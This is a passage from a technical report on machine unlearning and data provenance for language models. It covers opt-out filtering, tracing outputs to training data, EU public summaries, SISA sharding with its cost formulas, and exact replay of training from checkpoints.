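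Website owners use a file called robots.txt to list the pages that crawlers should avoid. Dataset builders who respect these files usually apply the version from the time of the crawl. Hernández-Cano and colleagues applied later objections to earlier crawls. They took the million English websites that contributed the most text, did the same for other languages, and fetched each site's robots.txt in January 2025. If a site blocked AI crawlers by then, they removed its content from all the crawls back to 2013. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the multilingual ones. They kept sites whose robots.txt they could not get.

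That last choice matters a lot for images. In one large dataset of web pages with images, excluding the sites known to object removed about 2% of the data, while keeping only the sites on the team's list would have removed about 96%.

The method works by website, so it can't find articles republished on other sites. It also depends on how recent the list is. Xu, Turki and colleagues write that if an owner opts out "this year", they exclude earlier crawls as well. However, the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) reports that version 1.5 used the same list as version 1.0, although version 1.5's data runs to April 2026. A site that first objected in mid-2025 would apparently still be in that data. If the site's pages were also in version 1.0's data, even a new list would not fully remove their influence, because version 1.5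 started from version 1.0's weights.

Apertus instead handles personal deletion requests by filtering the model's outputs. Its use policy, quoted in the forum thread *Apertus: Swiss Open Source LLM*, promises a file of hashes that reflects the requests and that anyone running the model can use as a filter. The policy advises downloading a new copy every six months. Filtering suppresses the information without removing it from the model, and a plain hash fails to match if the output is worded slightly differently.

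IAPP's *Why data subjects' rights to LLM training data are not relevant*, an opinion piece from an association of privacy professionals, argues that deleting someone's data from a training set does not change existing models. Records help with removal only when the pipeline also has a practical way to act on them.

### Tracing outputs back to training data

People often notice a problem in a model's answer before anyone knows which document it came from. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches the full training data of the open OLMo models for text that matches an answer. The largest of these models was trained on 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens. The search is fast because the index lists every position in the data, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows, so the tool can look up a phrase as if in a dictionary. It finds the longest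 stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the data, keeps the most unusual ones, retrieves up to ten documents for each and ranks them by relevance. This takes 4.5 seconds on average for an answer of about 450 tokens.

For removal, such an index is good at finding exact copies and quotations. The tool displays at most ten documents, though the underlying index can locate every occurrence. But the index leaves out later training sources that had already appeared in pretraining, so a match doesn't show every training stage that used the text. Liu and colleagues also warn that a match is not evidence that the document caused the answer.

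Small edits to code can make its source harder to trace. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) compared OLMoTrace with another search method on code with renamed variables and functions. Scores from 0 to 100 measured how near the top each method ranked the true source. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored about 30 to 45 points lower. It did better on snippets of 7 tokens, which rarely contained a renamed item.

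### The EU's public summaries

Most developers do not publish their training data, so outsiders have to rely on what the law makes developers disclose. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out a form that providers of general-purpose models have to fill in and publish. For data they crawled themselves, providers list the top 10% of websites by amount of content. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 sites, whichever is fewer. Providers do not have to name individual works. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that they answer questions about unlisted sites.

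A large publisher can therefore learn that a developer crawled its site, which may be enough to start a claim, but the author of a small blog will often learn nothing. The form does not show either of them which articles the developer trained the model on or when, so it cannot support the removal of a particular item.

The form is more useful for lineage. It has a field for existing models that the new one modifies and another for models that generated synthetic training data. How useful these fields are depends on how providers fill them in. In the Apertus 1.5 summary, the entry for model dependencies is "N/A", although version 1.5 continues from 1.0. The stated total of 17 trillion text tokens seems to include the earlier data, but readers have to infer this. The box for synthetic data is ticked, but no models are named.

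That is from one of the better summaries. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a review by the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, grades Apertus 1.5 B+ for transparency and A+ for usefulness. The graded summaries from OpenAI and Anthropic get C or C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness. The lab found 80 summaries. It also lists 46 models that it thinks need a summary but for which it found none.

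### Errors in hazard labels

Unlike a web address, a subject label is usually a classifier's guess. To filter toxic text from Apertus's training data, Hernández-Cano and colleagues trained a classifier for each of nine languages and removed the 5% of documents with the highest scores in each. A fixed share makes the amount removed predictable, but it doesn't depend on how much text is toxic. If 8% of the documents in one language were toxic, at least three-eighths of them would remain. The data covers more than 1,800 languages, so most had no classifier. The team also skipped code, mathematics and two educational datasets, which it considered filtered already. A developer looking for hazardous biology could not skip educational text, because much of it is likely to be there.

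Rare subjects make the problem worse. If 1 in 10,000 of 3.2 billion documents is hazardous, there are 320,000 hazardous documents, and a classifier that catches 95% of them misses 16,000. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless documents, it produces about 32 million false alarms, and only about 1 in 100 flagged documents is hazardous. Checking the flagged documents by hand at one minute each would take more than 500,000 hours. The developer could save money by raising the classifier's threshold, but would then miss more hazardous documents.

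These errors affect any design that relies on the labels. Nardo (2025) argues in *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* that a capable model will learn dangerous information from mislabelled text if that helps it predict the rest, and that removable modules handle this better than filtering does.

Better records can make the errors easier to correct. A developer that stores the classifier's score and version with each label can later move the threshold or rerun only the doubtful cases. Nardo suggests standard marker strings for each type of hazard, and a note in each dangerous document on what makes it dangerous. Such notes would help a developer separate, for example, one harmful protocol from an otherwise ordinary textbook. But authors would have to add them, and people who publish dangerous material on purpose have little reason to do so.

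### The record as sensitive data

The same notes would help people find dangerous material. A complete provenance record can also show which documents concern a particular person, which data a developer paid to license and which sites it crawled against their owners' wishes. Liu and colleagues warn that even their search tool could make personal, copyrighted or toxic training data easier to find. Developers therefore need to restrict access to the record, although a court's expert or a regulator may need to see parts of it.

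Replacing names and numbers with hashes gives limited protection. There are only 10 billion possible ten-digit phone numbers, so someone with a list of plain hashes could compute the hash of every number and look for matches. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents this, but a filter that the public can run has to include the key, which exposes it.

If the developer erases an item and its whole record, the next crawl may bring the item back. To prevent this, the developer has to keep something that identifies the item. A hash with a secret key reveals little about the text but misses any copy with a changed word. A fingerprint that tolerates small changes catches more copies but preserves more of the text that the developer was asked to delete.

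## Splitting the data into shards with separate models

A provenance record lets a developer find every training run that used an item, but repeating those runs still takes as much computation as before. One way to reduce that computation is to train several models on separate parts of the data, so that most of them never train on any given item. Bourtoule and colleagues proposed the best-known method of this kind, SISA, short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training.

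### How SISA works

For a classifier, which assigns each input to a category, the steps are:

1. Divide the data at random into $S$ shards, with each record in exactly one shard.
2. Train a separate model on each shard. The models exchange no gradients or other information.
3. Divide each shard into $R$ slices. Train the shard's model on the first slice, then on the first two together, and so on up to the whole shard, saving a checkpoint before adding each slice.
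4. To answer a query, run all $S$ models and combine their outputs, either by majority vote or by averaging the probabilities they give to each category.

When someone withdraws a record, the developer looks up its shard and slice, deletes the record, loads the checkpoint from just before that slice, and retrains the shard's model from there. The other $S-1$ models stay as they are. Removal is exact because those models never trained on the record, and the checkpoint was saved before the shard's model first trained on it.

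Any exchange between the models weakens this argument. Bourtoule and colleagues considered training an extra model to set the weight of each of the $S$ models. The extra model improved accuracy only modestly, and it too would have needed retraining if a record it had trained on was withdrawn. S K, Devarajan and colleagues (2026), in *IDSISA*, recover some accuracy by having a retrained model partly imitate the models of unaffected shards. If someone later withdraws data from one of those shards, the developer has to retrain that shard's model, every model that imitated it, and every model that imitated those.

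### The best case and the average case

Suppose ordinary training would make $e'$ passes over a shard of $D$ records. SISA instead makes $e$ passes in total, $e/R$ at each stage. Stage $i$ uses $i$ of the $R$ slices, so the whole shard costs

$$\sum_{i=1}^{R}\frac{e}{R}\cdot\frac{iD}{R}=\frac{eD(R+1)}{2R}.$$

For this to equal the ordinary cost, $e'D$, the number of passes must be $e = 2Re'/(R+1)$. The last stage then costs $2e'D/(R+1)$. If the withdrawn record is in the last slice, the developer repeats only that stage, which takes $(R+1)/2$ times less work than retraining the shard. The shard itself is $1/S$ of the data, so the best-case speed-up over full retraining is

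$$\frac{(R+1)S}{2}.$$

With 20 shards and 50 slices, this is 510. But only one record in 50 is in the last slice, and a record in the first slice requires repeating the shard's entire training. Averaged over all slices, the cost is

$$e'D\left(\frac{2}{3}+\frac{1}{3R}\right).$$

Slicing saves at most a third of the work on average, however many slices the developer uses. The late stages take the most computation because they use the most data, and nearly every removal repeats them. For one removal request at a random position in the data, 20 shards and 50 slices give a speed-up of about 30 times.

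### Several requests at once

Bourtoule and colleagues reported a speed-up of only 4.63 on Purchase, a dataset of shopping records, with the same 20 shards and 50 slices. They handled 8 requests in one batch and compared the work with a single full retraining. One random request misses a given shard with probability $1-1/S$, so the expected share of shards that $K$ requests touch is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{S}\right)^K.$$

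For 8 requests and 20 shards, this is 34%. Sharding alone would then give a speed-up of about 3 times, and slicing raises the estimate to about 4.2 times. The same calculation comes close to the results on two image datasets, SVHN (photographed house numbers) and ImageNet. In each case, the requests covered about 0.003% of the data.

| Dataset | Requests | Expected share of shards touched | Estimated speed-up | Reported speed-up | Accuracy lost, in percentage points |
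|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | 8 | 34% | 4.2 | 4.63 | Under 2 |
| SVHN | 18 | 60% | 2.2 | 2.45 | Under 2 |
| ImageNet | 39 | 86% | 1.4 | 1.36 | 19.45 (top-5) |

With 60 requests, the expected share of shards that need retraining reaches 95%, so sharding saves little. This fits Bourtoule and colleagues' finding that SISA helps when there are fewer than about three requests per shard. Handling the 60 requests one by one would be worse. Without slicing, each would require retraining on a twentieth of the data, which adds up to three full training runs.

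The formula depends on the number of requests rather than their share of the data, so larger datasets, which attract more requests, need more shards. Bourtoule and colleagues take a rate of about one request per million records from a study of Google's experience with the right to be forgotten. At that rate, the 3.2 billion documents behind the largest OLMo model would attract 3,200 requests. A single batch of that size would almost certainly affect every shard if the data were split randomly into 20. Keeping the share of affected shards at 34% would take about 7,700 shards, each with only about 600 million tokens.

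A single person's data can cause the same problem. If the developer assigns a forum user's 300 posts to shards at random, all 20 shards will almost certainly contain some of them. The developer therefore needs to keep all of an account's posts in one shard, and known copies of a document in the same shard as the original.

### Placing data by how likely people are to withdraw it

Developers can often guess which data will attract removal requests. Suppose a tenth of the data attracts nine tenths of the requests, and the developer puts that tenth into 2 of 20 equal shards. A batch of 8 requests then requires retraining on about 14% of the data on average, compared with 34% under random placement. For 60 requests, the figures are 36% and 95%.

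Bourtoule and colleagues tested, on SVHN, a different rule for assigning records to shards. They assumed that users came from three countries and that the country with 10% of the data would produce about half the removal requests. They sorted the records by probability of removal and filled each shard until its expected number of requests reached a limit, which gave 19 shards of unequal size. They report less retraining than with uniform shards, but an accuracy of 94.4% instead of 95.7%. Balancing the requests can't explain the saving by itself, because when every shard is equally likely to receive a request, the expected share of data to retrain on is the same as with an equal number of uniform shards. The method also assumes that the developer knows the probabilities and that they stay fairly constant.

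A developer can also put the riskiest data, such as a publisher's archive with an expiring licence, in a shard's last slice, where the best-case formula applies. If the archive has its own shard, the developer only needs to delete that shard's model when the licence ends. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) applies the same idea to whole categories. SISA normally spreads each category over all the slices, so removing a category means changing every slice. Putting different categories in different slices avoids this.

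Where requests are harder to predict, S K and colleagues group records by their features and by their estimated influence on a model's predictions. In tests on networks of up to 11 million parameters, a typical request affected 4 or 5 of 10 shards instead of 8 or 9. However, they estimate influence with a preliminary model trained on all the data, so a record that someone later withdraws may have affected which shards other records went into. Retraining its shard doesn't reverse that. Sorting by publisher or licence date avoids the problem because it requires no trained model.

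### Weak models and the cost of running them

The table gives the ImageNet loss in top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right category is among the model's five best guesses. A single model reached 92.87%. The full dataset has about 1,280 images per category, but each of 20 shards has only about 64, too few to train a good model. Combining the models' predictions recovers part of the loss, and averaging their probabilities recovers more than majority voting does. Across the ImageNet tests, the average loss in top-5 accuracy was 16.14 points with majority voting and 11.77 with averaged probabilities.

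Bourtoule and colleagues then tried transfer learning, which starts from a model already trained on other data. They fine-tuned copies of an ImageNet-trained model on 10 shards of CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 categories. This lost about 4 points of top-1 accuracy and less than 1 point of top-5 accuracy compared with fine-tuning one model on all of CIFAR-100. That is a good result for fine-tuning, but it did not fix the accuracy loss on ImageNet itself. The starting model was trained on all of ImageNet without shards, so removing an ImageNet picture would still require full retraining.

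Language model pretraining resembles the ImageNet case because no earlier model supplies general knowledge. Splitting OLMo's 4.6 trillion tokens into 20 shards would leave each model with 230 billion. If a fact appears in only one document, only one of the 20 models trains on it, and averaging its prediction with those of the other 19 dilutes it. In *Digital Forgetting in Large Language Models*, Blanco-Justicia, Jebreel and colleagues (2024) judge SISA impractical for such models because it loses the benefit of training on texts from different shards together, and because of the resources needed to store, retrain and use the models. With 20 shards and 50 slices per shard, the developer would have to store about 1,000 checkpoints.

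Slicing is also a poor fit for language models. It repeats the early data at every stage, but developers usually train on most pretraining text only once or a few times. *Fast Exact Unlearning for In-Context Learning Data for LLMs* (2024) drops slicing even for fine-tuning, because its models converged after one pass. A removal then requires repeating, on average, half of one shard's training run.

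The same paper points out that running $n$ shards multiplies the computation for each query by $n$. A classifier needs one vote per input, but a language model produces text token by token, so all the models would have to run for every token. By a rough calculation, this extra computation soon cancels the savings from retraining only one shard. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token, and generating text takes about 2. If all 20 models are as large as the single model they replace, retraining one shard instead of everything saves about 5.7 operations per parameter for each token in the full dataset. Running 19 extra models takes 38 operations per parameter for each token generated. The extra computation therefore cancels the saving from one removal once the service has generated 0.15 tokens for every training token, or about 690 billion tokens for OLMo. A million users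 who each received 10,000 tokens a day would reach that total in 69 days.

Distilling the 20 models into one student would leave the developer with only one model to run, but any removal would then require retraining the student. *Efficient Verified Machine Unlearning For Distillation* (2025) divides the student into several models, each of which learns from its own fixed group of teachers. A removal then affects only one of these models, but the developer again has several models to run.

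Sharding is more practical for fine-tuning, where all the shards can share one pretrained model. *SAFE Machine Unlearning With Shard Graphs* (2023), for example, trains small adapters instead of whole models on the shards.

### Effects on different groups of people

Sharding could harm minorities because each shard contains only a fraction of a small group's data. Zhang, Pan and colleagues tested this in *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair* (2023), using small networks that predicted people's income, whether they would open a bank deposit, and whether they would commit another crime. Before any removals, using 5 to 20 shards had no consistent effect on fairness between sexes, races or age groups, though accuracy fell by up to 10% on the two larger datasets. Removing 1% to 20% of the records at random had no clear effect on fairness either.

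They then removed half the data of one group, such as men or women. SISA with request-aware shards was fairest in nine of ten comparisons on one measure, the ratio between the rates at which two groups receive the favourable prediction. This ratio does not measure how often the predictions are correct. *Group-Robust Machine Unlearning* finds that when the removed data comes mostly from one group, a model's performance for that group falls. This can happen with any removal method, whether or not it uses shards.

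The evidence on language models is less favourable. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Kadhe and colleagues, who found that SISA can make these models less fair and adapted a method for correcting their outputs. Bourtoule and colleagues also warn about request-aware placement, which groups the data most likely to be withdrawn. People whom a model treats unfairly may be more likely to withdraw their data, so this placement could put much of a minority's data into a few shards. Developers should therefore measure accuracy for each group before sharding and again after large removals.

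### When requests depend on the model

SISA's proof of exact removal assumes that removal requests don't depend on the random choices made in training. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021) points out that people may withdraw their data because of what a published model revealed about them. The guarantee can fail for such requests, which are called adaptive.

Their simplest example uses a dataset with exactly two copies of every record, divided at random into three shards. Each shard's model is a lookup table that gives the right label for records in its shard and a blank for all others. The final answer is a majority vote, so the system labels a record correctly only if its two copies are in different shards. If both copies are in the same shard, two of the three models return a blank. The system is therefore right for about two thirds of the records.

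Now suppose people withdraw exactly the records that the system labels correctly. Only pairs that share a shard remain, so SISA's updated models get every remaining record wrong. Retraining from scratch would randomly divide the remaining records again and get about two thirds of them right. The updated models never trained on the withdrawn records, but the result still differs from retraining from scratch because the requests depended on the original division into shards, which SISA kept.

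Gupta and colleagues also tested SISA on three image datasets, with the shards' models made public. Neural networks tend to be overconfident about their own training data, so they guessed that each image belonged to the shard whose model was most confident of the right label. They then withdrew the images they had assigned to half of the shards and checked whether those shards' models had become less accurate on average than the others. This would happen half the time after full retraining with a new random division of the data, but with SISA the rate differed significantly from one half on all three datasets.

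Their repair starts from a guarantee that allows some difference from retraining. For every set $E$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[\text{updated models} \in E] \le e^{\alpha}\,\Pr[\text{retrained models} \in E] + \beta,$$

except for unlucky sequences of requests, which have probability at most $\gamma$. When requests are independent of the training randomness, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are all zero. To extend the guarantee to adaptive requests, the developer makes three changes:

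- Draw each of the $k$ shards independently, including each record with probability $1/k$. A record can then be in several shards or in none.
- Publish only combined predictions, with enough randomness to satisfy differential privacy. This limits how much any one input can change the probability of an output. Here the protected inputs are the random choices behind each shard, not the training data.
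- Keep count of the predictions, since each one reveals a little more about the shards. When the total reaches a set budget, draw new shards and retrain everything.

These changes are expensive. With 20 shards, about 36% of the records would end up in no shard at all. If $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ set the total privacy budget and each prediction uses $\varepsilon'$, the number of predictions before full retraining is

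$$\left\lfloor \frac{\varepsilon^2}{8\,\varepsilon'^2 \ln(1/\delta)} \right\rfloor.$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.5$, $\varepsilon' = 0.01$ and $\delta$ of one in a million, this allows 22 predictions. A language model makes one prediction per token, so it would run out within a sentence or two. The guarantee would also be loose, because shrinking one part of $\beta$ requires increasing $\varepsilon^2k$, which also increases $\alpha$. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems give no useful numbers in most realistic settings. In their image experiments, however, adding a modest amount of noise during training defeated the attack and reduced accuracy only slightly, though a different attack might still succeed.

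The objection matters most for privacy requests, which people often make after seeing what a model does. When a publisher's licence ends on a date fixed before training, the removal request doesn't depend on the model. Gupta and colleagues note that deterministic methods are safe from adaptive requests. A developer could therefore assign data to shards by a fixed rule, such as the publisher's name, and fix every other random choice in training. A comparison model retrained without the removed data would then use the same shards and random choices, so the requests could not make it differ from the developer's updated model. This requires training runs that the developer can repeat exactly, which is difficult on large parallel systems.

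## Saving checkpoints and replaying training without the removed data

A developer can also train one model on all the data and still avoid some of the retraining. During training, the developer regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and the optimizer's state. To remove data later, the developer loads the last checkpoint saved before the model first trained on that data, then repeats the rest of the training without it. In the toy run with records A, B and C, removing C means restoring the weight of 3 from after B, while removing A means starting again from 0 and retraining on B and C.

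The removal is exact because the checkpoint was saved before the model trained on the forget set, and the repeated steps leave that data out. The checkpoint has to be older than the first use of anything in the removal closure. If the model trained on a reprint of an article a week before the article itself, the developer has to restart from a checkpoint saved before the reprint was used.

### A log for repeating the run

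In the 2026 version of *Unlearning at Scale*, Abdullah X describes how to make a replay match a reference run bit for bit. The training program processes examples in microbatches, groups small enough to fit in a processor's memory, and adds up the gradients of several microbatches before each optimizer step. An execution plan, fixed in advance, gives every example a slot in a particular microbatch. For each microbatch, the program also writes a 32-byte record to a log. The record contains:

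- a hash of the examples' identifiers, in order;
- the seed for any random numbers;
- the learning rate;
- the number of the optimizer step;
- a flag showing whether the microbatch completes that step;
- the microbatch's length;
- a checksum for detecting damage to the record.

A separate file lists the identifiers behind each hash. To remove a forget set, the developer then does the following:

1. Load the latest checkpoint from before the first slot that held a forgotten example.
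2. Build a new store of tokenized training data without the forget set, and check that none of its identifiers remain.
3. Repeat the logged microbatches in order, with the same seeds and learning rates. Put a dummy example with zero weight in each forgotten slot.
4. Skip an optimizer step if all the examples that contributed to it are gone.

The loss has to be a sum over the examples, so that a dummy with zero weight adds nothing to the gradient and leaves the other examples' contributions unchanged. With an average, the result would also depend on how many examples the program counted. The fourth step matters because AdamW uses running averages of earlier gradients, so it can change the model's parameters even when the current gradient is zero.

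For comparison, Abdullah X made a separate reference run from the same checkpoint and plan, using the original data store but with dummies in the same slots. Two runs that start in the same state and receive the same numbers at every step must end in the same state. The proof is simple, and the experiments test whether real training software meets its conditions. Because the two runs share most of their code, a bug in that code could affect both and go unnoticed.

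### Three models from the same remaining data

Empty slots and repacked batches led to different models in the four tests, which used Pythia 160M, a small open language model. Abdullah X also tried a third method, dropping the forgotten examples from their microbatches, which makes those microbatches smaller. Of the three methods, only keeping the slots and filling them with dummies matched the reference exactly. This table shows the distances between the final weights and the reference.

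| Examples removed | Share of optimizer steps replayed | Distance with smaller microbatches | Distance with repacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, early in the run | 100% | 3.19 | 3.24 |
| 203, in the middle | 80.3% | 1.72 | 2.60 |
| 203, late | 40.8% | 0.33 | 1.95 |
| 1,013, at random | 100% | 3.24 | 3.19 |

In exact arithmetic, dropping an example would give the same gradient as setting its weight to zero, but computers round their results, and changing a microbatch's shape can change the rounding. Dropping 20 early examples moved the weights about as far from the reference as dropping 1,013 random ones. The distance seems to depend more on how long the runs have had to diverge than on how much data was dropped. A larger distance does not show that a model is worse.

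Repacking the remaining data is closest to what a developer would do when training from scratch. Keeping the removed examples' slots and filling them with dummies leaves some steps with fewer real examples than usual, but others can check the result exactly. The content of the forget set doesn't affect this replay, because the dummies are the same whatever data they replace.

Replaying training can fail to remove the data's influence if the developer copies decisions from the original run that the removed data affected. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a training program that skips five optimizer steps whenever the gradient becomes unusually large, which happened twice in the run. If a removed document had caused one of those jumps, copying the skips into the replay would preserve a trace of that document. The program would have to apply the rule again during the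 replay.

Packing several documents into one training window also makes removal harder. In Abdullah X's tests on Pythia, each slot held one passage of fixed length. For OPEN-1B, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, the program joined documents end to end and cut the result into windows of 4,096 tokens. The average document had 1,356 tokens, so a window held about three. Dropping a whole window to remove one document would also remove text that the developer is entitled to keep. The developer would instead have to set that document's loss to zero and replace its tokens, because otherwise they would still serve as context for the next document in the window.

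### Results on larger models

Abdullah X also tested Pythia 2.8B and Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. The Llama test used TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors, and removed 400 of them.

| Model | Examples removed | Original run | Replay | Log size compared with one checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 1,013 of 20,256 | 370 seconds | 311 seconds | 0.200% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 1,013 of 20,256 | 3,183 seconds | 3,136 seconds | 0.037% |
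| Llama 3.2 1B | 400 of 4,000 | 1,723 seconds | 1,715 seconds | 0.019% |

Every replay matched its reference in both weights and optimizer state, including all 2.8 billion weights of the larger Pythia model. Replays with nothing removed also reproduced the original runs exactly. The logs were tiny and consisted mostly of lists of identifiers. But replaying the two larger models shortened the run by less than 2%, because the replays had to start from the beginning.

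All three experiments started from models that others had already pretrained, so exact removal applies only to data used in the further training. The Pythia tests used passages from Wikipedia, which was also in Pythia's pretraining data, so the starting weights probably still reflected some of the removed text.

The Llama test shows that an exact match can reveal little about behaviour. Abdullah X compared how strongly the original and replayed models preferred right answers to wrong ones on the 400 removed questions. The two models' score distributions differed by only 0.015, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. The fine-tuning may not have taught the model much about these authors, but Abdullah X did not test the model before fine-tuning, so the experiment cannot show whether it did.

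### How far back a replay has to go

Suppose a run reads $T$ examples once each, in random order, and the developer has to remove $m$ of them. The other $T-m$ examples fall into $m+1$ gaps: one before the first removed example, one after the last, and one between each neighbouring pair. By symmetry, all the gaps have the same average length, $(T-m)/(m+1)$. The average position of the first removed example is therefore

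$$\mathbb{E}[K]=\frac{T-m}{m+1}+1=\frac{T+1}{m+1}.$$

Even with a checkpoint just before that position, the developer has to repeat everything from there on. The expected share of the run is

$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}[K]-1}{T}=\frac{m}{m+1}\left(1+\frac{1}{T}\right).$$

For a large dataset, this is almost exactly $m/(m+1)$.

| Scattered examples to remove | Expected share of the run to repeat |
|---|---|
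| 1 | 50% |
| 8 | 89% |
| 20 | 95% |
| 203 | 99.5% |
| 1,013 | 99.9% |

In the Pythia 2.8B test, the formula puts the first removed example at about the 20th of 20,256, and it was actually in the second optimizer step. The share of a run that must be repeated depends on how many examples are removed and hardly at all on the size of the dataset. Removing a forum user's 300 posts would require repeating 99.7% of a run on average, whether they made up a thousandth of the data or a billionth.

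Training for several passes over the dataset makes this worse. With $E$ passes, the first use of any example falls in the first $1/E$ of the run. Removing one random example then requires repeating an average of $1-1/(2E)$ of the run, which is 75% for two passes and 90% for five. Near-copies have a similar effect, because each additional copy makes an early first use more likely.

Replay is therefore poorly suited to removing scattered personal data. Replaying a single model's training repeats half the run on average, while splitting the data into 20 shards limits the retraining for one request to a twentieth of the data.

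### Placing removable data late

Developers can put all the data that people are likely to ask them to remove in the last tenth of pretraining, instead of using the random order the formula assumes. However many requests arrive for that data, they then have to repeat at most that tenth and any later stages. At Olmo 3's pace, the last tenth of pretraining takes about 5 days and post-training another 9, so a removal would take about two weeks instead of eight. By the earlier scheduling rule, starting a replay every 16 days would meet a 30-day deadline.

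Within the late part of training, the developer should group data by source, so that a replay that removes one publisher's archive can start where that archive begins. The data most likely to be recalled should come last. If one publisher's licence ends in 2027 and another's in 2030, the archive whose licence ends in 2027 should come after the other.

Placing the removable data late in training also provides a fallback. The checkpoint saved just before that data has not been trained on it, so the developer can post-train a spare model from that checkpoint in advance. If a court orders immediate removal, the spare model can replace the main one during the replay, though it will probably do worse on the subjects that the late data covers.

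The disadvantage of placing data late is that models may remember it better. *Hubble* (2025) inserted book passages, biographies and test questions at different stages of pretraining, and found that models can forget sensitive text if they stop encountering it. It therefore recommends placing such text early, although replay takes less compute when the text comes late. The right choice depends on which removal requests the developer expects. Late placement makes sense for an archive that a publisher may withdraw, because the developer will have to remove it exactly even if the model has forgotten the wording. For stray personal details that nobody is likely to ask about, early placement reduces the chance that the model will repeat them, though it does not remove their influence from the weights.

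The effect of late placement on what the model learns from the data is harder to predict. Learning rates usually fall towards the end of training. On OPEN-1B's schedule, the rate is only about 12% of its peak when the last tenth begins, so each late example changes the weights less, but less training follows to overwrite what the model learned from it. A final stretch of only news could also make the model worse at other things, so the developer would need to mix in ordinary data, which can stay in the replay. Before choosing late placement, a developer could train two small models, one with the removable data last and one with it spread out, and compare their abilities and memorization.

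### Reversing stored updates

Amnesiac unlearning subtracts only the stored updates that involved the removed data. It needs no replay but is only approximate, as the toy run showed. Removal can be exact if the developer instead undoes all the stored updates, from last to first, and then repeats the training without the removed data. Undoing C, then B, then A returns the toy weight to 0, and repeating B and C gives 3.5, the same as training without A. The 2025 version of *Unlearning at Scale* proposes this for recent steps. At each step, the program records which bits of the weights and optimizer state changed. Flipping those bits back restores the earlier state exactly, whereas ordinary subtraction can leave rounding errors.

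The stored changes work like a checkpoint at every step, but for OPEN-1B they would need about 16 gigabytes per step before compression, or 1.3 petabytes for the whole run of 80,957 steps. Abdullah X therefore suggests storing them only for a limited number of recent steps. The developer then doesn't have to go back to an older checkpoint when a removal request involves data the model has just been trained on.

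### Repeating a run on many processors

Abdullah X's exact matches all come from runs on a single GPU. Large runs use thousands, which makes it harder to repeat a calculation exactly. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the total. If a computer keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. GPUs divide long sums among many small processors, and the order of additions can vary with timing or with the number of GPUs.

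In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) split an 8-billion-parameter model across four GPUs instead of two and found that some of its predictions changed even without any training. With 4-bit numbers, which make training cheaper, 18 times as many predictions changed as with 16-bit numbers. Such small differences can grow during training, and *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that two runs of the same configuration can produce meaningfully different models as a result.

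These differences do not prevent removal, because a replay from a clean checkpoint excludes the forget set even if its rounding differs from the original run's. The developer only needs to know which examples the model had been trained on by that checkpoint. Exact repetition makes the removal easier to check, because anyone who repeats the replay should get the same bits. The developer can also test the system before any request arrives by replaying part of the run with nothing removed.

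Engineers disagree about whether exact repetition is practical in large-scale training. In *OpGuard*, a paper on a debugging system at ByteDance, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) consider it too costly, if not infeasible, to make the whole production system deterministic. They mention that Google did so for its PaLM model, whose training could resume from any checkpoint with identical results. But they consider this fragile on a fleet with several generations of GPUs and frequent software updates, where one changed library can break it. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on a large model, describes deterministic calculations throughout training and calls the slowdown "minimal". In one of its methods, each processor stores its partial sums separately, and these are then added in a fixed order. DeepSeek was designing software for one model, while ByteDance has to support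 several training frameworks and kinds of hardware, which may explain much of the disagreement.

The amount of computing needed also depends on what has to stay the same. *DASH* (2026), which speeds up one part of deterministic training by up to 1.28 times, reports that turning on deterministic mode reduces throughput by up to 37.9%. Rhyner and colleagues cite a figure of only 2% for NVIDIA's Megatron Core training software. Both figures are for repeating a run with the same setup. A removal request may arrive years later, when the developer has replaced the GPUs, so the replay may have to match across different hardware.

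| System | What can change without changing the result | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V4* | An example's position in a batch | "Minimal" |
| Rhyner and colleagues | The maker of the GPUs, or how the work is divided among them | 11.8% to 60.5% more time per step on larger inputs |
| Donaghy and colleagues | The number and type of processors, including ordinary computer chips | About 5 times slower than standard software |

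Rhyner and colleagues reduce the computation needed by checking when rounding cannot occur. Sums of products of 4-bit numbers often fit exactly into the wider format that GPUs use for totals, so the order of addition doesn't affect the result. Their system recalculates a total only when it cannot confirm that the total is exact. Their training runs were identical on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs, but lasted only 200 steps.

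In the longer test, Donaghy and colleagues trained OPEN-1B on 400 billion tokens with 48 GPUs over about four weeks. Engineering problems forced them to restart from checkpoints several times, and they used hashes to check the repeated steps. This is good evidence that a developer can repeat parts of a multi-GPU pretraining run exactly, though the team did not remove any data.

Faulty hardware can also make a replay's bits differ from the original run's. Zhou and colleagues found 21 machines that had passed the manufacturers' health checks but produced wrong numbers without reporting an error. If such an error affected the original run, a correct replay would differ from it with or without the forget set. A developer who finds a mismatch therefore can't assume that the removal went wrong.

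### Storing checkpoints and deleting old ones

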